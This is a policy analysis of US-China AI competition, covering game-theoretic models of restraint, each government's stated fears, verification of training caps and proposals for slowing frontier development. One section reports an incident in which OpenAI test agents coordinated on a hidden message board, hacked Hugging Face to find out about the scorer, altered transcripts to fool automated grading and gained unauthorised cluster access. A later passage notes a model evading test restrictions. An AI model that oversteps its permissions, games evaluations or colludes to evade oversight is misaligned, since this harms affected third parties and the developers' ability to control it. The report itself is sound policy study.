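Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a government could accept the danger and race anyway. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and believes that doing so carries a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would end in either catastrophe or Chinese dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead.

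We can extend this example to test the step from "racing is dangerous" to "restraint is rational". Let d₁ be the chance of disaster if a state builds superintelligence itself, and d₂ the chance if its rival does. Let k be how bad the rival's dominance would be compared with a disaster, and y the chance that the rival goes ahead while the state holds back. Suppose that a state that races will win, and that it values winning only as protection. Restraint is then the better choice when

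y × [d₂ + (1 − d₂) × k] < d₁

The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| What the state believes | d₁ | d₂ | k | Restraint is better if y is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious whoever builds it | 20% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| The danger is small | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 10% |
| It would be more careful than its rival | 10% | 40% | 0.5 | 14% |
| The rival's dominance would be worse than a disaster | 20% | 20% | 1.5 | 14% |

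Whether an agreement lasts therefore depends both on how much each government fears losing control of AI and on how much it trusts its rival. A government that considers the danger serious can keep to an agreement despite a one-in-three chance that its rival is cheating, but one that thinks the danger is small needs to be about 90 percent sure that its rival is complying.

The table also leaves out any value a state places on winning. If a state sees a 20 percent chance of disaster and values a safe victory more than a quarter as much as it values avoiding disaster, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. At a 5 percent chance of disaster, about a twentieth would be enough. Katzke and Futerman exclude this case by assuming that governments want only to survive. A government that wants to dominate, or that thinks the world would be much better under its leadership,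 again faces a prisoner's dilemma.

The Lowy Institute's "suicide region" is an extreme case in which states fear a rival's victory more than a disaster. Its example is a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, which no normal company would build but which two rival governments would both rush to finish. In the formula, if the risk of disaster is 50 percent whichever state builds, and the rival's dominance is one and a half times as bad as a disaster, a state should still hold back when the chance that its rival will go ahead is below 40 percent. Both governments therefore have reason to build only if each thinks the other is fairly likely to do so, because holding back would then do little to reduce the risk of an explosion.

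### What the two governments say they fear

President Xi has publicly called for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen, and in Washington he put AI first among the subjects he wanted to discuss. A US official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) connected Xi's remarks to growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology.

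However, calls for "human control" can reflect several fears. One is that AI will escape everyone's control, as the Party journal *Qiushi* warned in November. Another is that the wrong people will control it. Chen Yixin, a top Chinese security official, wrote in September that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political and ideological security. Keeping up with the United States in AI would help China against hostile foreigners, but not against AI that nobody controls.

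Beijing's attitude to slowing down is also less clear than it first appears. Beijing made its charge of "fearmongering" in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for a global slowdown. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China. Global Times objected mainly to those parts, describing the essay as a "Cold War playbook". No government is likely to welcome a slowdown proposed on those terms. The more direct evidence that Beijing rejects limits is Trump's claim, just before the September summit, that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, but this is only his account of China's position.

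US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lists uncontrollable AI agents among possible topics for the dialogue, but he seems to fear a Chinese victory more. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", he said on September 8, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. This is closer to the winner-take-all expectation than Trump's remarks about second place are. Bessent appeared to be speaking partly to Americans who oppose data centers near their homes, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

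Two of his other remarks fit the conditions under which a government that fears AI would still race. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that he told a congressional committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". He may have meant that America has better intentions rather than better engineering, but either belief makes racing look safer than restraint. He also said "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. If y is close to 100 percent, none of the governments in the table should hold back, however much they fear the technology.

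Some Chinese commentators reason about the United States much as Bessent reasons about China. NDTV Profit's article also quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this was why it was pushing for leadership. Gao doesn't speak for the government.

Trump mostly seems to think the danger is small. Before the September summit, he dismissed warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. By November he was more cautious, telling the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI is "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. In the same speech, he opposed "globalist regulation".

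The two governments therefore share a worry about accidents and misuse, but there is little sign that they share the fear of losing control described in *The Manhattan Trap*. Beijing's fear alone would also not be enough. If Washington thinks the danger is small and races, Beijing can no longer prevent a disaster by holding back, and must also consider what it would lose by finishing second.

### The Hugging Face incident

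The most detailed evidence in 2026 that AI agents can escape their developers' limits comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had meant to keep the agents, models working on separate tasks, isolated from each other and from the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble had started earlier, in training. An agent left a note for other agents on a shared software server on May 12, and another reached the internet two weeks later. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later dealt with a security problem on the server didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the server in early July, which happened to erase the messages. OpenAI then resumed testing, and by July 8 the agents had a new message board.

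*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

- About 1,200 agents used the board by July 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.
- About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined it.
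- Agents altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, always on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The agents mostly seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Many agents already had the required answers, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check that, so the attack gained them nothing.

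In their recorded reasoning, the agents also called the attack unethical and outside their task, then gave helping the group as a reason to join. One agent hesitated until another posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorization. A few agents refused to take part.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It was not a loss of control as this report uses the term, because OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them. But agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, and OpenAI's alarm did not go off until July 19. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. A country that relied on its rival's laboratories to report such incidents would learn of them only after the laboratories had noticed them.

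The evidence suggests that a careful company could have prevented the attack, so a government might conclude that AI needs better security rather than a slower pace. During the attack, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its public products. In a later test, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

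The independent investigation was also limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

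### Changes in words and in conduct

By late August, OpenAI had paused trial-and-error training of the latest models it intended to release, put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, and moved staff to safety and security work. Comparable sacrifices by the US or Chinese government are harder to find.

The White House at first monitored the situation, CNA's *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported on July 23. Two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. By then, Democratic senator Ron Wyden and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon had both criticized his response and blamed his ties to the technology industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump’s tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue*.

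The administration has a program for testing frontier models before release, but it predates the incident. Trump ordered it in June, and the order ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

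On September 29 the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the announcement to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. These steps came after both the Hugging Face attack and public calls from several industry leaders for a slower pace, so it is hard to tell how much the attack itself contributed. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked officials at the government's AI testing center to report informally to one of its offices. Some people worry that this could weaken the center's independence.

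Beijing's visible response has also consisted mostly of documents. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* came out in September and the *Qiushi* article in November. Both treat self-improving AI as a more serious danger than earlier texts did, but only their timing links them to the attack. In November, Zhipu still said it wanted its next model to train itself.

The channel for reporting AI incidents is the most likely example of a change in both governments' conduct. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed it, and Beijing agreed within days. The Hugging Face attack plausibly made the idea easier to accept. But the channel requires little of either government and doesn't slow any laboratory. In Shenzhen, only days after Washington had tightened its chip controls, the two sides also pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi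 embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

### Western alarm and its Chinese equivalents

Most of the people publicly identified with this alarm are Western. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Amodei's September essay predicted that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers slowed down. These people know the technology well, but some run companies that a slowdown would affect, and none of them can tell us what Chinese leaders believe.

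Chinese experts who write about the dangers of AI may have dangers other than loss of control in mind. In *China's AI Strategy*, an essay from October 2025, the scholar Di Dongsheng worries mainly about unemployment, inequality and social conflict. He compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a quest for divine enlightenment and expects the American AI bubble to burst. Rebecca Arcesati, who studies Chinese technology policy at a German research institute, says his thinking partly reflects the debate among China's most influential technical experts and policy advisers. The essay is still one person's view, and it appeared nine months before the attack.

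The *Qiushi* article is better evidence that fear of losing control has reached the Chinese leadership, though one article can't show how many officials agree with it. A survey of Chinese AI researchers from before and after July 2026 would show whether the attack changed expert opinion there. Evidence of Chinese concern would also affect how American officials expect China to act. Officials who hear mainly from worried Americans could easily conclude that nobody in China is worried, and so overestimate the chance that China will race regardless of what the United States does.

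## What would let a shared-holder arrangement survive the belief

Washington and Beijing are not equally afraid of losing control of AI, so that fear alone probably can't hold an agreement together. A shared-holder arrangement, in which both countries keep frontier AI within common limits, would also have to survive each side's suspicion that the other intends to win outright. Its chances would improve if finishing second were less harmful, breakout were harder, both sides had more time, or they stopped expecting the winner to take all.

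### Making second place safer

In the earlier model of a leader and a laggard, the laggard broke a pause when the winner took everything, but kept it if the loser could expect about a fifth of the winner's prize. An agreement could therefore survive if the winner promised the loser access to its AI, part of the income from it, or the medicines it helped to discover.

The laggard would discount the winner's promise to share the prize by the chance that the winner breaks it. If the promised share is 30 percent, the laggard has to be about 70 percent sure of receiving it, which is a lot of confidence to place in a rival with nothing left to fear. If the winner does take all, nobody can force it to keep the promise. The promise is believable if the laggard can still retaliate, but then coming second would not be as bad as the winner-take-all belief implies.

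The benefits would therefore have to arrive before anyone wins. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find that states could already verify transfers of knowledge or chips, but that the sender has to accept the risk of misuse. Chips are a particularly awkward form of compensation because they also help the laggard break out. President Trump has ruled out much sharing for now. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said after the September summit, "I'm not looking to open it up", because he thought the United States was leading by at least a year.

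Research on keeping AI under control is easier to share, because neither country gains if the other has an accident. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that both countries publish this research, and suggests that the United States might publish some even if China published nothing. But methods for making AI follow instructions also make it more useful, so some of this research would help a competitor.

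Joint development would do the most to help a shared-holder arrangement survive winner-take-all beliefs, because partners in a single project would reach the goal together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* lists a blueprint for multinational development among its publications. Harack and colleagues consider pooled projects highly verifiable even today, and cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that involved states' core interests. But a partner could take what it learned into a secret national project, or seize the shared machines on its own soil. A joint project would therefore still need limits on AI work outside it.

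China's leaders would also fear second place less if they were sure they could always retaliate with nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use these weapons. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls this the two leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security. The statement addresses the danger of a machine starting a nuclear war, but it doesn't stop either country from using AI to hunt the other's submarines.

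A promise not to do that would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. A more modest step would be to agree on how to handle an AI accident that affected nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of such an accident should reach both leaders quickly.

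### What inspectors could check

A government has less reason to cheat if it expects its rival to catch it early. One useful limit would be a cap on the computing power used in a single training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses such a cap in place of a more direct safety rule, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write one. The cap would need regular revision, because if developers doubled the efficiency of training every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after three years.

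Harack and colleagues judge how well states could verify different agreements.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or sharing chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
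| Regulating what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A training cap belongs in the fourth row, so the two governments could not fully verify one signed tomorrow. Each can already observe the broad outline of its rival's AI program without the other's help, such as large investments in chips and electricity. They could also start interviewing staff fairly soon, but Harack and colleagues don't think an agreement should rest on interviews alone.

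Full verification would have to show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the model or the data. Harack and colleagues describe how this could work:

1. Equipment in a country's data center produces a "cryptographic commitment" for each computation. This is a short string that fixes which code and data the computation used but doesn't disclose them.
2. The country later sends the real code and data to a neutral data center, which both sides have built and guard together and where neither can read what the other submits.
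3. The neutral center confirms that the material matches the commitment, tests it against the rules, and reports only the result.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. Another option is to put new devices in the network equipment around the chips. Harack and colleagues think designing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused effort, though nobody yet knows how hard or expensive this would be at scale. Building new verification features into the chips themselves would take several years, and each country might suspect the other of hiding something in the design.

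Harack and colleagues are fairly cautious about technology in these estimates. They assume, for example, that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centers, so inspectors would have to cover those too. They are more optimistic about politics, since the whole timetable depends on governments deciding to build the system.

The hardest task may be finding computers that a country hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts more than 20 verification methods into six layers and warns that a system is only as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors catch 95 percent of violations at declared data centers but only 30 percent at secret ones. A cheater will use a secret one, so the chance of detection is 30 percent. In Gan's model of a pause, a 30 percent chance is almost enough to deter cheating when the gain from breakout is small, but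 far too low when the gain is large.

A limit on automated AI research would be harder to verify than a training cap, because such research consists of running finished models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that auditors enforcing its preferred rules would have to identify the interactions in which AI is automating AI research. An AI that debugs software for a bank may look much like one that debugs a training program. Until auditors can distinguish these uses, governments would probably have to limit the computing power available to laboratories instead.

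### Buying time, and the argument over who stays ahead

Verification takes years to build, which is one reason to want AI to advance more slowly. In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). More than 1,300 people signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, according to the Center for American Progress. The signatories want the US government to support international efforts to slow automated AI development, but did not specify how.

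Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the laboratories face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast". He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, as described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees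 have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also wants the democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He would deny China advanced chips and stop its companies from copying American models through distillation. The size of the lead matters partly for practical reasons. By Gan's figures, the United States could gain about a year by itself with a six-month lead, but doing so would use up the whole lead. To gain two years, it would need a bigger lead or China's cooperation.

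Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to keep China behind. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China Daily called it a "coordinated play" by American executives to preserve US dominance, and compared it to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Beijing did acknowledge that AI is dangerous. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the essay by China's security minister, Chen Yixin, had listed six principal risks that same weekend.

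The objection is strongest if the winner takes all. A government with that belief would see the plan as a request to accept a slow defeat. Salib (2026) likewise argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second. He concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. Such threats are risky because China can also restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centers rely on Chinese components.

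Whether the United States keeps its lead depends on what the two countries agree to slow. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries halve their speed. China still has the same distance to cover, but covering it now takes a year. If they agree on a common ceiling, the United States reaches it first and waits, and China eventually catches up. A ceiling would therefore be much easier for Beijing to accept and much harder for Washington. The United States might accept one that took effect only after inspections were working, because it would then get something in return for giving up its lead.

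American supporters of pacing mostly prefer to keep the US lead over China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend it to gain time for managing risks and to strengthen the US position in negotiations. They would set thresholds at which automated research becomes too dangerous, then give companies incentives to move resources into safer work. They say they aren't sure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

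The thresholds would be hard to set. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to less than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A 1 percent monthly risk would accumulate to about 11 percent in a year. Nobody can yet measure such a risk nearly that precisely.

Another objection is that the people proposing a slowdown are still racing. Amodei published a second essay on pacing shortly before December, and the blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. Beijing could fairly give the same reply if Washington proposed a slowdown.

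### Shared tests, shared words and response levels

A government that stopped expecting a permanent winner would need fewer guarantees. Joint tests might help persuade it, for instance by showing that submarines were still hard to find. But alarming results could push both governments to race, and a country could submit a model weaker than its best.

Joint tests for loss of control over AI would be easier to agree on, because both countries' models misbehave. In August, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around restrictions in a British government test, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The Center for American Progress wants American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack and answer their questions. It also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint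 testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

Neither government is well organized for this work. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. China has a similar problem. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, with export controls off the agenda. That would be much easier to start, but it would not address either side's fear that the other will win.

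The two countries could begin by agreeing on vocabulary for AI risks. According to The Straits Times, Chinese regulators described loss of control in their 2024 safety framework, writing that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2025 version, they added a sudden "leap" in intelligence. American researchers would recognize these concerns. CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests borrowing three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, and risks to society as a whole.

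Experts at CISS and Brookings have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since 2019, and each institution has published three reports on terminology, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). But the governments' September texts still don't define an AI incident.

In a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, discussed by the Center for American Progress, Beijing also signaled two conditions for talks: Washington should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and it should first show that any rules bind American companies. The think tank believes the United States has mostly met the second condition, because it already restricts the release of some American models. But the White House has kept its testing framework secret, so Chinese officials can't check this.

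Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposed response levels for AI in September 2026. Levels agreed in advance could make a violation less dangerous, because each side would know what to expect from the other. They would also fill a gap in the research, since *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) leaves open what states should do once they discover a violation. The levels could fail if the two sides disagreed about which level applied to an event, or if one side thought it had no time to start at the lowest level.

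### A training cap that one side secretly doubles

Suppose two countries, A and B, limit the computing power of each training run, and B secretly uses twice the limit. Recent progress has been equivalent to about a tenfold increase in computing power each year. At that rate, doubling the limit is worth about three and a half months of progress. That advantage is real but hardly decisive, so A's reaction depends mostly on what it expects B to do next.

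B splits the 90-day run between a declared data center and a secret one so that the declared half looks legal. On day 60, A's analysts notice heavy electricity use at the secret site. B says the site runs chatbots and that failing to declare it was a clerical mistake. A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B is breaking out. Inspectors could settle the question, but they need another 30 days.

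A can leave the agreement and race now, or wait for the inspectors. In the repeated game used earlier, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and an open race is worth 10. If A waits and B is breaking out, a strong winner-take-all belief leads A to expect permanent defeat, which it values at −50. With a weak belief, A expects to get nothing for three periods and then rejoin the race, an outcome worth about 7.

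| | Strong belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|
| Value to A of waiting if B is breaking out | −50 | 7 |
| A waits if it thinks the chance of breakout is below | 25% | 88% |
| A's choice at 40% | Leaves and races | Waits for the inspectors |

If A holds the strong belief, it ends the agreement on day 60 and starts training the largest model it can. It may also threaten to sabotage B's data centers. B no longer has any reason to hold back, so it races too. The same would happen even if B had been telling the truth about the chatbots.

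Under the weak belief, the inspectors confirm the violation on day 90, as B's run finishes. A then applies a response both sides agreed on beforehand. B has to open the secret site and skip its next large run, while A may train one model at the doubled limit. By about day 180, A has roughly caught up and the agreement is still in force. B gained at most three months and lost the secrecy of its site, so a government that also held the weak belief would have had little reason to cheat.

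The other changes could help A wait even if it kept the strong belief. Without them, A would wait only if the chance of breakout was below 25 percent. If guaranteed benefits and a safe nuclear deterrent made defeat worth −10 instead of −50, that limit would rise to 50 percent. If AI advanced slowly enough to halve the chance that a month's delay proved fatal, the limit would rise to 40 percent. Both changes together would raise it to 67 percent. Better verification would instead show A sooner whether the site was running chatbots.

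### Which changes could start first

The table ranks the four changes from the least dependent on trust to the most. The ranking is a judgment, and some parts of each change could begin before others.

| Change | Dependence on trust | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
| Changing beliefs | Low for shared terms and response levels, because neither side gives anything up; higher for joint tests | Terms and levels now, joint tests once each government puts someone in charge |
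| Making breakout harder | Low once the system works, but each side must first let inspectors in | Development now, full checks on data centers in a few years |
| Buying time | Considerable until inspectors can confirm that both sides have slowed down | Standards within each country now, a joint slowdown later |
| Making second place safer | Highest for promises that a winner would have to keep | Publishing safety research now, guarantees and joint development much later |

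Shared terms could start soonest but would do little to restrain a government that was sure the winner takes all. Verified limits could restrain it because they don't depend on its goodwill, but they need years of preparation. Washington and Beijing could start developing the verification equipment before they agree on any limit. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes American technology policy as torn between striking deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls. Verification would help with both, since each requires Washington to know where the chips are.
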